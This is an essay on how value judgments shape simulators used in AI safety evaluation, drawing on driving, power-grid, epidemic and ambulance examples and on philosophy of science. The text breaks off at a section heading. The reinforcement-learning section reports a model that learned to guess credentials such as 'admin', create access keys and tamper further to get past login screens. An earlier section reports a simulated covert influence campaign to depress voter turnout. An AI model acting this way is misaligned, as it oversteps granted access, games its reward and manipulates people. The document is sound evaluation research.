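# Value judgments in the design of simulators used for AI safety evaluation

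## What a simulated safety evaluation is

In a simulated safety evaluation, an AI system acts inside a computer simulation of some part of the world, and testers judge from what happens whether the system is safe enough to use. Developers of self-driving cars rely on such tests, as do researchers who train software to operate power grids and, more recently, companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The simulation's builders decide which people and machines to include, how these behave and which consequences to record, and those decisions limit the harms that the test can find. Many of the decisions are value judgments about what matters, to whom and how much, which facts alone do not settle.

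### The parts and how they connect

Suppose an AI system, the *system under test*, is driving a car towards a pedestrian crossing. The *simulator* is the program that computes how the modelled part of the world changes in response to actions. It supplies the driving system with synthetic camera images, and the driving system brakes, steers or accelerates. The simulator then moves the car, moves the pedestrians and other drivers according to their own rules, and supplies new images a fraction of a second later. Those pedestrians and drivers are *simulated agents*, a term for every actor in the simulator except the system under test. Engineers call this closed-loop testing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system's actions affect what it observes next, which does not happen when a tester replays a fixed recording.

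While the loop runs, the simulator records *outcome variables*. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test of the autopilot that comes with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers logged the number of collisions, the minimum distance between road users, and the time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The paper calls all three "metrics", but here a *metric* is the rule that turns recorded quantities into a score, such as the share of runs with at least one collision. The evaluator reaches a verdict by comparing the score with a threshold chosen beforehand, for example that no more than one run in 10,000 may end in a collision.

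Traffic varies, so evaluators learn little from one run. They draw many situations from a *scenario distribution*, the set of situations the evaluation runs and how often each occurs. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports about 9,000 runs of a baseline condition and about 50 runs of each of 200 conditions with injected errors. A run ended when the car crossed safely, caused a collision, or halted indefinitely because it found no safe opportunity to cross. A crossing that forces another driver to brake hard therefore counts the same as an uneventful one, unless another logged variable distinguishes them.

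Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, sets out the whole procedure in symbols. Let G be the scenario distribution and C a set of constraints, that is, things which must not happen. The evaluator draws N situations from G, lets the system act in each one, and computes

p̂ = (number of runs that violate C) / N.

The system passes if p̂ ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold that the responsible institution sets. Duffey adds a condition on tail risk, the average loss in the worst fraction of runs, because one system can do far more damage than another that breaks the rules equally often. The arithmetic is simple, but people have to supply G, C and ε.

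In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish three goals an evaluator may have: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Each goal requires defining failure first. Corso and colleagues define it as any violation of a specification, the written description of how the system should behave. A harm outside the specification therefore does not count as a failure, however serious it is.

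For driving systems, the law sometimes sets the threshold. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), regulations often provide both a metric and a reference value for a specific requirement, so that each test case ends in a pass or a fail. The regulations also contain "soft" requirements without such numbers. For these, the manufacturer has to show how the system responds in relevant scenarios and argue that the response is good enough.

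### Why evaluators simulate

The most obvious reason to use a simulator is that real-world tests can be dangerous. Testing an unproven controller on a live power grid could black out a city, and road tests expose other road users to the failures that testers are looking for. Real-world testing is also expensive. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that automated vehicles have a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require new evidence.

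Simulators can also produce events that a fleet of cars may never encounter. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, has published scenes from its simulator that include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a reckless driver going off the road. The Decoder reported that Waymo's cars had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions of miles in virtual worlds.

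Finally, an evaluator can put two versions of a system through the same situation and compare them. This is harder in practice because some simulators give different results when a tester repeats the same run. The hallucination researchers also did not archive the random seed (the starting number that fixes a program's chance events) for each run, so others cannot easily reproduce individual runs.

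Several organisations have recently based safety claims on simulators. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which a program called the Critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the Simulator tests the improved driving software while the Critic verifies the fixes. Waymo releases the new software only after confirming the "absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. The driving software, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying AI model. This makes the cycle efficient, but if the shared model represents something badly, the driving software could mishandle it, the Simulator could fail to test for it and the Critic could fail to flag it. Waymo does not rely on simulation alone, and it writes that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars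 meet when driving fully autonomously.

Regulators have started to write simulation into their rules. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Under them, manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and the virtual tools must meet credibility criteria, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In November the International Organization for Standardization published a common method for judging virtual test environments. According to *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News), the method examines how the environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. In minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the group that drafted the UN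 regulations explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its overall safety argument and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail criteria.

For language models, the simulated world can be a social network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the company told a version of the model with reduced safety training to run a covert influence campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. In one scenario the goal was to depress voter turnout, and in the other it was to inflame social divisions. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. It reported median scores at the hardest level of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range it associates with its upper risk threshold for manipulation. The company still called the result inconclusive. The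 scores were close to the test's maximum, and the campaign's targets were other instances of Claude, so nobody knows whether the campaign would have persuaded real people.

That second reason also applies to reassuring results. In July 2026 Anthropic had used the same method, also with simulated targets, to report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation.

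### Four kinds of simulator, and a newer one

Traffic simulators contain roads, signals, vehicles and often pedestrians. Researchers at Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona built CARLA, which simulates what a car's sensors would detect on the road. The German Aerospace Center built SUMO, which simulates streams of vehicles moving through a road network. Developers use such programs to test driving systems and traffic-light software.

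An epidemic simulator contains simulated people who meet at home, at work or at school and infect one another. The Institute for Disease Modeling in the United States built Covasim to study COVID-19, and researchers at Sony AI and their collaborators built PandemicSimulator. The AI systems tested in such simulators recommend when to tighten or relax restrictions.

Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, models generators, power lines, substations and customer demand, along with maintenance work and sudden line failures. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned it into 39 standard tasks for AI controllers. A controller has to keep a grid running for a simulated month, in five-minute steps, by rerouting power or changing the generators' output.

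Economic simulators contain workers, firms or households that earn, trade and pay taxes. In Salesforce Research's AI Economist, simulated workers gather materials, trade them and build houses. An AI planner, which is the system under test, sets the tax rates.

More recently, evaluators have begun using language models to play the people. Examples include Anthropic's influence test and Petri, a set of open-source tools that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates situations for the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception and other misconduct. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

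### Reinforcement learning, reward and proxy reward

Simulators are also used to train AI systems, usually by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to a higher total reward become more likely. A simulator allows a very large number of trials, including disastrous ones, without risk to anyone.

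Somebody has to write the rule that produces the number. In RL2Grid the reward at each step is

R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost.

The first term rewards the controller for keeping the grid running. The second depends on how far the lines stay below capacity and turns negative when they overload. The third subtracts the cost of changing the generation schedule and of lost energy. The weights α, β and η set how much of one goal the controller should give up for another.

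Designers usually want something from a grid, or from an assistant, that is harder to state than this, so they reward something measurable that tends to accompany it, called a *proxy reward*. Training then reinforces whatever earns the proxy reward, even when it isn't what the designers want. Anthropic found a case of this while training Mythos 5.1 to operate computers. A small fraction of the practice tasks opened on a login screen, but the instructions contained no password. The scoring favoured attempts in which the model guessed common credentials such as "admin", or created new access keys to get past the screen.

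The company then tested the habit in practice environments without the fault. Every model it tried guessed at credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in around 20% of runs. Since the other models guessed too, the test alone does not show how much of the habit came from this training run. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training.

Developers use a reward to train a system and a metric to evaluate it, but they often take both from the same simulator. If the simulator does not represent a harm, training will not penalize the system for causing it, and the test will not detect it.

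### A wrong number, too few runs, and something missing

A simulated evaluation can mislead in three ways that are easy to confuse. The pedestrian crossing shows the difference.

*Parameter error* is a wrong number in the model. For example, simulated pedestrians might walk at 1.4 metres per second when people at the real crossing average 1.1. Such an error can make the test too easy, so that it misses real failures, or too hard, so that it reports failures that do not occur in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the first result *false confidence* and the second *false alarms*. The remedy is to measure real walking speeds and correct the number.

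*Sampling error* comes from too few runs. If the car has no collisions in 50 runs, its collision rate in the simulator could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. After 9,000 runs without a collision, that upper limit falls to about one in 3,000. More runs reduce this error, but Anthropic writes that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well.

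*Omission* means that the model leaves something out entirely. For example, the simulated crossing may have no wheelchair users, or the program may record collisions but not the delay to an ambulance stuck behind a hesitant car. Nine million runs would give very precise estimates of what the program does measure, but no information about the risk to a wheelchair user or the harm to the patient in the ambulance. The model contains no faulty value to correct, and its output doesn't show that anything is missing.

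A little algebra makes the difference clearer. Write p* for the real rate of violations, p_G for the rate the simulator would show after endless runs, and p̂ for the estimate from the runs that the evaluator could afford. Then

p̂ − p* = (p̂ − p_G) + (p_G − p*).

The first bracket is sampling error, the only part that the usual confidence interval covers. The second bracket includes errors from wrong parameters and missing agents. A missing outcome variable does not appear in the equation. If no constraint in C concerns ambulances, then p* does not include ambulance delays, and an evaluator could reduce both brackets to zero without learning anything about those delays.

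The line between a parameter and an omission is not always sharp. A simulator may be able to produce cyclists while the scenario distribution sets their frequency to zero. That setting is a parameter and is easy to change, but it has the same effect on cyclists as leaving them out of the simulator. In a milder example, Anthropic says in its card that its automated behavioural tests have relatively thin coverage of situations with several AI agents and of very long tasks. Filling that gap would require writing new scenarios rather than running the existing ones more often.

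Research on simulator accuracy mostly examines what the simulator already contains. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the "reality gap", which they define as the difference between a simulated thing and its real counterpart. About three quarters of the studies try to narrow the gap, mainly by making scenarios, road users and sensor data more realistic. This work can show that simulated pedestrians move too smoothly, but it is less suited to showing that a group of people is missing, because there is then no simulated version to compare with the real one.

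Omissions come from choices, which an evaluator faces in roughly the following order. The evaluator first decides which harms to consider, including who could be hurt and how. The evaluator then chooses which agents the simulator will contain, how they will behave, and which groups of people it will distinguish. The next choices are which events count as failures, how severely to count each one, and how to combine gains and losses for many people into one number (*aggregation*). Finally, the evaluator checks what the evaluation misses and reports the choices, the reasons for them and the harms left untested. Few evaluators start from nothing, though. Those who use CARLA or Grid2Op inherit the choices that its builders made, often for a different purpose. Early gaps are hard to repair later because, for example, no weighting scheme can count people whom the simulator does not contain.

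## Telling a value judgment from a technical constraint

A team that leaves wheelchair users out of a simulated crossing can often give a technical reason, such as a tight deadline or a lack of data on how wheelchair users cross. Such reasons may well be true, but they don't explain why the team spent its limited time on, say, more realistic rain. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about which research choices evidence can settle and which also depend on values. Most of their examples come from medicine, climate science and epidemics, but the arguments apply equally to simulators that test AI systems.

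### Why accuracy does not settle what to model

No simulator can be a complete copy of the world. *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* (Harvard and Winsberg, 2022) starts from a view that is well established among philosophers who study models: a model is adequate or inadequate for a purpose, rather than true or false. The simplest epidemic models, for example, can explain why some epidemics slow before everyone has caught the disease, but they cannot predict how many people will fall ill under particular restrictions.

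This holds even for numbers that look like plain facts. A climate model that leaves out the effect of the Earth's rotation may make up for it by using a value for gravity that varies from the equator to the poles. In such a case, only a "false" number is adequate. Other numbers have no true value. Ice crystals in clouds fall at different speeds, but a modeller may still have to enter one speed for all of them.

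Harvard and Winsberg call choices of this kind *representational decisions*. They include decisions about what to put into a model and how to represent it. The model's purpose guides these decisions, and that purpose reflects what somebody cares about. Parker and Winsberg (2017) point out in *Values and evidence* that weather forecasters work hardest on rain and surface temperature because these affect people's daily lives, and care less about the exact wind speed high above the ground.

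Even when people agree on a model's purpose, someone still has to decide how accurate it needs to be. *Scientific Models and Decision Making* (Winsberg and Harvard, 2024) gives the example of a climate modeller who could leave out the sources and sinks of carbon. The model would then be ready sooner and cost less, but its results would be less accurate. The modeller can use evidence to estimate roughly how much accuracy would be lost, but not to settle whether the saving is worth it.

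### Inductive risk and the value-free ideal

According to the *value-free ideal*, social, ethical and political values may influence which topics scientists study and what people do with the results, but scientists should keep them out of the evaluation of evidence as far as possible. The philosopher Richard Rudner challenged this ideal in 1953 by pointing out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Parker and Winsberg's example, we should demand stronger evidence that every parachute in a batch will open than that customers will like a new shampoo bottle design.

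Harvard and Winsberg define *inductive risk*, a term that Carl Hempel introduced in 1954, as the risk of endorsing a false claim about the world. An evaluator takes this risk when declaring a driving system safe, because even 9,000 runs without a collision cannot rule out a small chance of one. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on how harmful a collision would be and how harmful it would be to keep a good system off the road.

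Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. For a simulated evaluation, this would mean reporting the estimated rate of violations, p̂, with its margin of error, and letting a regulator choose the threshold ε. This attractive division of labour is still the main defence of the value-free ideal.

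One standard answer is that a scientist who reports a probability is also making a claim that could be wrong, and so still has to judge whether the evidence for that probability is good enough. Jeffrey was more cautious than his reputation suggests. On Harvard and Winsberg's reading, he treated the value-free ideal as an open question because his proposal required a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and nobody had one.

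Heather Douglas, in work published in 2000 and 2009, extended the argument from the final conclusion to the steps leading to it. For example, a researcher testing whether a chemical causes cancer may be unable to tell whether some of the tumours are malignant. Counting the doubtful ones as malignant makes it less likely that a dangerous chemical will pass as safe, but more likely that a harmless one will look dangerous. In Parker and Winsberg's summary, Douglas accepts a role for values here when researchers are substantially uncertain which method would be most accurate, the methods lead to different kinds of error, and some of those errors would be particularly bad.

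### Representational risk

Douglas's argument is about mistakes. Harvard and Winsberg add *representational risk*, the risk of making a representational decision that is inadequate for its purpose. The purpose may be the modeller's own or a later user's. An inadequate decision can lead people to believe something false, but it can also do damage when every reported result is true.

Harvard and Winsberg's main example is the clinical trial. A company may compare a new drug with a placebo and correctly find that the drug works better. Doctors and patients usually want to know whether it works better than the treatment they already have, which the trial doesn't test. Harvard and Winsberg distinguish incomplete results from irrelevant or distracting ones. In the worst case, powerful institutions repeatedly design studies around their own purposes and leave unjust gaps in what everyone else can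 know.

Both risks can arise from one model. In April 2020 the biologist Carl Bergstrom used a simple epidemic model to argue on Twitter for a 30-day lockdown at the peak of an epidemic. He wrote that it would reduce the share of people infected from 90% to 70%, and in India would save more than five million lives. He assumed that the virus killed 2% of those it infected, two to four times the rate in a newspaper article he had co-written. *Scientific Models and Decision Making* treats the forecast as a case of inductive risk, because the figures could be wrong, and judges that they proved far from true. The model also left out hunger, schooling and deaths from other causes. A government that cared about those effects would have lacked essential information even if the forecast had been exactly right.

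Jeffrey's division of labour does not help with this second problem. The evaluator chooses the scenarios and constraints before the regulator sets ε, and even the strictest threshold cannot make up for a harm that those choices leave out.

### Value judgments in AI evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly concludes that evaluations of generative AI are "inherently value expressions of those who conduct them". An evaluator has to decide which harms are important enough to measure, and turning a harm into a number involves further judgments. For instance, a test that measures social bias by how strongly a model associates certain jobs with men or women assumes that bias does its harm through those associations.

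Somebody also has to decide which score is good enough. Weidinger and colleagues compare a system that gives access to news with one that helps with creative writing. The same test can count factual errors in both, but errors matter more in the news system, so a different threshold may be appropriate. They argue that thresholds should come from legitimate sources, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or fair deliberation that includes the people affected.

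Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, put some of these judgments into a formula. A team chooses the evaluation *a* with the highest value of

expected information gain − Σ wⱼ · (expected ethical harm of type j) − expected cost.

The harms include those that the test itself causes, for example when a company tests a driving system on public roads, and later harms that the test fails to predict. The weights wⱼ represent how much the team cares about each type of harm, such as loss of privacy or unfair treatment. The information gain has no weight in the formula, but it also depends on the team's priorities, because the team has to decide what is worth finding out.

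Neither paper measures how often a different value judgment would have reversed a verdict. They show that such judgments are unavoidable in principle, but not that they usually affect the verdict.

Duffey's 2026 procedure largely follows Jeffrey. The responsible institution supplies the values by setting ε, and the evaluator does the calculation. Winsberg, however, argues in *Managing Values in Science* (2025) that "packaging values for transfer" between scientists and other people is a practical impossibility, and that proposals that depend on it will run into great difficulties. He is writing about science in general, but a simulated evaluation involves many choices besides ε, and an institution would have to state its priorities precisely enough to settle all of them.

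### Objections and replies

A defender of the value-free ideal may accept all of this and call it harmless, since everyone agrees that interests determine which questions scientists ask. On this view, a team that studies collisions rather than ambulance delays has chosen one research question over another, and its answer about collisions is no less objective for that. Parker and Winsberg concede part of this point when they describe the influence of priorities on a model's results as "a variation on the familiar point" that what we know depends on what we thought worth investigating.

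They then argue that priorities also affect the answers. Scientists cannot calculate with everything they know, so they use a simplified model and accept larger distortions in the parts they consider less important. Suppose that several rich countries build global weather models and none gives priority to rainfall in certain African countries. People there may then receive less reliable flood forecasts, even though the forecasts answer the question they are asking. The same could happen in a traffic simulator whose builders modeled cars carefully and cyclists hastily. Its estimate of how often the system under test hits cyclists would deserve less trust than its estimate for cars, even if the report gave both to the same number of decimal places.

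The objection also leaves out how people use a safety evaluation. A botanist does not claim to have described the rocks, but an evaluator who calls a car "safe" makes a claim about more than collisions. *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about the word "benefits", which already involves a judgment of what is good for people. The word "safe" involves a similar judgment. The objection therefore holds for a report that claims only to have counted collisions, but not for one that concludes the car is safe.

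A second defence is to state every result conditionally. People can accept the statement "In this simulator, with these scenarios, the system caused no collisions in 9,000 runs" whatever their values. Stating the conditions is also good practice because it stops readers from assuming too much. But a true conditional statement may still be useless for the decision at hand, as the lockdown forecast would have been for a government worried about hunger. The car will also drive on real streets, so somebody eventually has to decide whether to rely on the result there. That person makes the value judgment that the evaluator avoided, and probably knows less than the evaluator about what the simulator leaves out.

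In practice, a model can also have more parameters than any reader can keep in mind. The epidemic model that Imperial College London used in March 2020 had almost 900. *Scientific Models and Decision Making* adds that modellers themselves can rarely explain all the reasons behind their choices, since they make many of these choices together and by rough overall judgment.

In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker suggests a partial solution, which is to report results less precisely. For example, the UN's climate panel calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. Different modeling choices might move an estimate from 75% to 80%, but the outcome would still be "likely". Coarser statements reduce the influence of values on the reported result, but they don't help when something has been left out of the model.

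Engineers are most likely to object that they had no choice. If nobody has measured how wheelchair users move through a crossing, the builder would have to invent their behaviour, and the resulting false confidence could be worse than an acknowledged gap. Limited computing power is an equally real constraint. Parker remarks that a climate simulation has to finish before the climate changes.

Harvard and colleagues reply that modellers who lack good data on a group still have at least two alternatives. They can use poorer data or data from somewhere else, or they can decline to build the model because its results would be too incomplete without that group. A third option for the crossing is to simulate wheelchair users at a wide range of speeds and look for the speed at which the car begins to fail. This needs little data on real behaviour and would show the team whether better data are worth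 collecting.

Leaving wheelchair users out may still have been right. Poor data can mislead, and if a team declines to build a simulator, the company may put the car on the road with less testing. But the reply shows that the missing data did not force that choice. Somebody compared the alternatives and judged that an evaluation without wheelchair users was better than a rough one or none. Limited computing power similarly restricts how much a simulator can contain, but usually doesn't determine what to leave out.

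### A test for a single choice

If an informed person with the same facts but different priorities would choose differently, the facts alone did not determine the choice, and it involves a value judgment.

A simple calculation from *Scientific Models and Decision Making* shows why this works. Suppose a builder can represent something in two ways, R₁ and R₂. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that each leads the model to overestimate a danger, and assume that otherwise it will underestimate it. Let U₁ be the value that the builder places on overestimating and U₂ the value placed on underestimating. The builder should choose R₁ if

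U₁P₁ + U₂(1 − P₁) > U₁P₂ + U₂(1 − P₂),

which simplifies to

(U₁ − U₂)(P₁ − P₂) > 0.

If R₁ is more likely to overestimate the danger, then P₁ − P₂ is positive, and the choice depends on whether the builder thinks overestimating the danger is less bad than underestimating it. Two people can therefore agree on both probabilities and still choose differently. If P₁ equals P₂, the builder's values don't affect the result, and neither option is better by this calculation. The calculation ignores the size of the errors and the cost of each option, so it only roughly describes how builders choose.

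The Imperial College team faced a decision of this kind when it needed death rates for COVID-19. One source was the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship where everyone had been tested but few people were middle-aged. The other was the Chinese province of Hubei, which had a much larger outbreak. Nobody knew how many people had caught the virus there, so researchers estimated the number from evacuation flights on which six of 689 passengers were infected. The Hubei rates implied that 2.9% of the infected people on the ship would die, but the observed figure was 1.4%. Someone who worried most about deaths from the virus had a reason to prefer the Hubei data, while someone who worried most about the harm from restrictions had a reason to prefer the ship's. The team used the Hubei data, though *Scientific Models and Decision Making* does not claim that the team's members consciously reasoned in this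 way.

Here are three invented choices to try the test on.

A team building a traffic simulator has time to add only one more kind of road user before its deadline, either wheelchair users or electric scooter riders. The team knows that scooter riders have more accidents in total, but that each wheelchair user faces a higher risk. Someone who wants to prevent as many injuries as possible would add scooter riders, while someone who prioritizes the people at greatest risk would add wheelchair users. The deadline is a real constraint, but the choice between the two groups is a value judgment.

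A team building a power grid simulator needs a failure rate for the simulated lines. It has a short record from recent stormy years and a long record from calmer decades, and experts cannot say which will better predict the next ten years. Someone mainly worried about blackouts would use the higher rate from the stormy years, while someone mainly worried about rejecting a controller that would make electricity cheaper would use the lower one. The choice is therefore a value judgment, although it looks like an ordinary question about data. If new research showed that the recent record predicts failures much better, the choice could become technical.

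A third team is choosing between two programs that detect when simulated objects touch. Both report the same contacts in every situation the simulator can produce, and both are equally easy to use and maintain, but one needs half the computing time. People who care most about pedestrians, cyclists or the company's budget would all pick the faster program, so this choice is purely technical. It would also involve a value judgment if the faster program sometimes missed thin objects, such as a blind person's cane.

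The test works only when limited to people with reasonable priorities, since one can always imagine somebody who likes slow programs. It also cannot show which choice is right or how much the choice matters. To find out how much it matters, the evaluator can run the simulation both ways and see whether the verdict changes.

### How old choices become hidden

An evaluator can apply the test only to choices somebody notices. Many were made years ago, and the simulator's current users may never have thought of them as choices.

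Modellers build complex models in layers. Parker and Winsberg describe how modellers represent one process in a way that suits their priorities at the time, and later represent a second process so that it compensates for errors in the first. Ten years on, the priorities may have changed, but a more realistic version of the first process could make the whole model perform worse, because the second would still compensate for the old errors. Modellers therefore tend to leave the old layer alone.

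Suppose a city's engineers adjust their simulated drivers until the queues at junctions match real traffic counts. The drivers react too slowly but leave smaller gaps than real drivers, and these errors cancel out in the queue lengths. Another team later uses the same drivers to test a self-driving car. The errors may not cancel out in a near-collision, because both make a crash more likely. If the second team corrects only the reaction time, the queues will no longer match the counts and the simulator will look less accurate.

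Using climate models as his example, Winsberg argues that values unavoidably enter scientific estimates. In Parker's reconstruction of the argument, scientists estimate the probability of future warming from the results of existing models, and those results depend on many past decisions that evidence did not settle. Social values often settled them instead, and nobody can now work out how each decision affected the results. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that in a very complex model it may be impossible to say how much each part contributes to the model's successes and failures. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, disagrees, arguing that climate scientists do trace errors to their sources. Where that is possible, an evaluator can also find out how an old default affects a simulator's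 results.

Parker raises a different objection to Winsberg's argument, that convenience rather than values may have filled the gap that evidence leaves. Scientists might add a process to a model because they already have the code, it is easy to fit in, or a leading group has done the same. As an account of motives, this is probably true of many simulators. The builders of a driving simulator may have left out wheelchair users without holding any view about them. But convenience does not justify relying on the simulator to judge whether a car is safe for everyone. The test is whether the facts alone can justify a choice, so it works even when the builders never thought about values.

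Convenient assumptions can also spread far beyond their original use. Harvard and Winsberg quote a health economist who said of one model's assumptions that "me and another guy made it up in a week" to meet a deadline. People in a distant country were still using them when the economist gave the interview. The Imperial College model also developed from an earlier model of influenza. Weidinger and colleagues see the same tendency in AI evaluation, where choices about what to measure tend to persist and spread.

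Reusing a simulator also makes it harder to say who is responsible. *Scientific Models and Decision Making* notes that when a policy guided by a model overlooks some harm, the fault may lie with the builders who left it out, the officials who relied on one kind of expertise, or both. An evaluator who reuses a simulator has a role between those of builder and official. Keeping a default setting is a new decision, because a setting adequate for reproducing traffic queues at junctions may not be adequate for judging whether a car is safe.

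## Listing the harms and checking whether the simulator can show them

The simplest way to guard against inheriting another team's gaps is to write a *harm list*, a list of who could be harmed and how, before choosing the simulator. The evaluator can then check, for each harm, whether the evaluation's result would change if the system under test caused it. If not, the harm is *undetectable* in that evaluation, and the evaluator has to change the simulator, look for the harm another way, or report that nobody tested for it.

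### Why the list comes first

People who already know what a simulator records may find it hard to think of harms it doesn't record. Ambulance services are one example. Researchers have simulated them for decades and now use simulators to test AI dispatchers. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) compares ways of sending one or two ambulances to a call, and every metric it reports comes from simulated travel times. An evaluator who started from such a simulator would probably list late arrivals but might not think of a caller who cannot make the operator understand the address.

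Researchers often leave out even well-known delays. De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment*, cite a review of earlier studies. In 66% of them, the researchers set the time for telephone triage (judging over the phone how urgent a call is) to zero or did not mention it. In 47%, they left out the time crews spend handing patients over at the hospital. De Santis and colleagues warn that omitting delays before departure can make a strategy for repositioning ambulances look much more effective than it is.

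The case for writing the list first rests on examples like these rather than on an experiment, but the order costs almost nothing.

Each entry should name the harm without specifying how it happens. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, points out that a check that looks for a stolen file in one place misses it if the agent saves it under another name. Similarly, for an ambulance dispatcher, "a patient waits too long" is a better entry than "the dispatcher chooses the wrong station".

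### Where to find the harms

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), one of the methods safety engineers use to list harms, does not require a simulator. It begins with the losses people want to avoid, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains. Analysts write down these losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls whom, identify the control actions that would be unsafe, and ask why each might occur.

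For an AI ambulance dispatcher, one loss is that a patient dies waiting. The hazard is that somebody needs an ambulance and none is on its way. The dispatcher could create this hazard by sending an ambulance too late or to the wrong address, or by ending the call too soon. It might end a call too soon because the caller is deaf, too ill to speak, or speaking another language. An AI system can create a hazard even when it operates exactly as its developers trained it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, adds that hazards can also arise when retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. For example, a city might buy a dispatcher for routine calls and later let it answer all calls.

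Incident records contain harms that have already happened, including some that analysts would not have thought of. *The Need for More Prehospital Research on Language Barriers* (Tate, 2015) describes a study of Minnesota's ambulance records in which language barriers were the second most common cause of delay. In *Emergency Medical Services Time on Scene and Non-Transport*, crews spent an average of 17.7 minutes at the scene with patients who were deaf or hard of hearing, compared with 14.9 minutes when there was no communication barrier. The extra time may reflect careful treatment rather than harm, but it is a good reason to add these patients to the list and investigate whether they are being harmed.

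Records have gaps too, because somebody chose what to record. *Factors affecting communication time in an emergency medical communication centers* (Bensoussan, Vannier and colleagues, 2025) uses 108,548 patient files from a dispatch centre near Paris to study why some calls take longer. It cites earlier research in which language barriers increased the time to dispatch a team by 33% or 43%, depending on the type of team. But its data came from the standard fields in the centre's software, and the fields it lists do not include the caller's language.

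People who never call an ambulance leave no call record, so the evaluator has to find and interview them. Khanom, Jones and colleagues held focus groups with 35 asylum seekers and refugees in England and Wales for *Navigating Emergency Care After Injury* (2026). Several participants had been unable to communicate with 999 emergency operators and said nobody offered them an interpreter. One man left the scene of a road accident on his bike because he expected a long wait. A mother decided not to call again after staff asked whether she had a social worker, because she feared trouble with the authorities.

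Interviews with professionals might have produced a different list. The ambulance staff in *Perceptions of Prehospital Care for Patients With Limited English Proficiency* described many barriers to treating patients who speak limited English, but were unaware that these barriers affected the quality of care.

### Four conditions for detecting a harm

With the list in hand, the evaluator can compare it with a candidate simulator. An evaluation can detect a harm only if it meets four conditions:

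1. *Representation.* At least one variable in the simulator changes when the harm happens.
2. *Influence.* The actions of the system under test can change that variable.
3. *Reach.* The simulated scenarios lead to the harm often enough.
4. *Sensitivity.* The metric depends on the variable enough to move the verdict.

It is easy to overlook whether the system can influence a harm, because a simulator can record something without letting the system affect it. The ambulance simulator in *Supporting Fair and Efficient Emergency Medical Services in a Large Heterogeneous Region* includes the time for triage, but draws it at random from a distribution based on past calls. In a test of an AI that answers the phone, triage would take just as long however confusing the AI's questions were. The design of a real dispatch system probably does matter. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for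 Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021) examined 597 cardiac arrest calls in Los Angeles. When callers spoke limited English, a new dispatch system was associated with faster recognition of the cardiac arrest and an earlier start to chest compressions.

Whether a simulator test shows a harm depends on how rare the harm is. If a harm occurs in one call in 100,000, a test with 10,000 calls has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. More calls would help, as would scenarios written to produce the harm.

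A simulator's sensitivity to a harm depends on the metric. De Santis and colleagues focus on *coverage*, the share of calls that an ambulance reaches within a target time. If the target is 15 minutes, a delay that lengthens a wait from 12 minutes to 16 lowers coverage, but one that lengthens it from 16 minutes to 40 does not, even though the patient is far worse off.

An evaluation that fails any of these conditions cannot detect the harm. The evaluator may also wrongly think the evaluation meets them all, which is a reason to plant known harms in the simulator and check whether the evaluation detects them.

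### States that the simulator cannot tell apart

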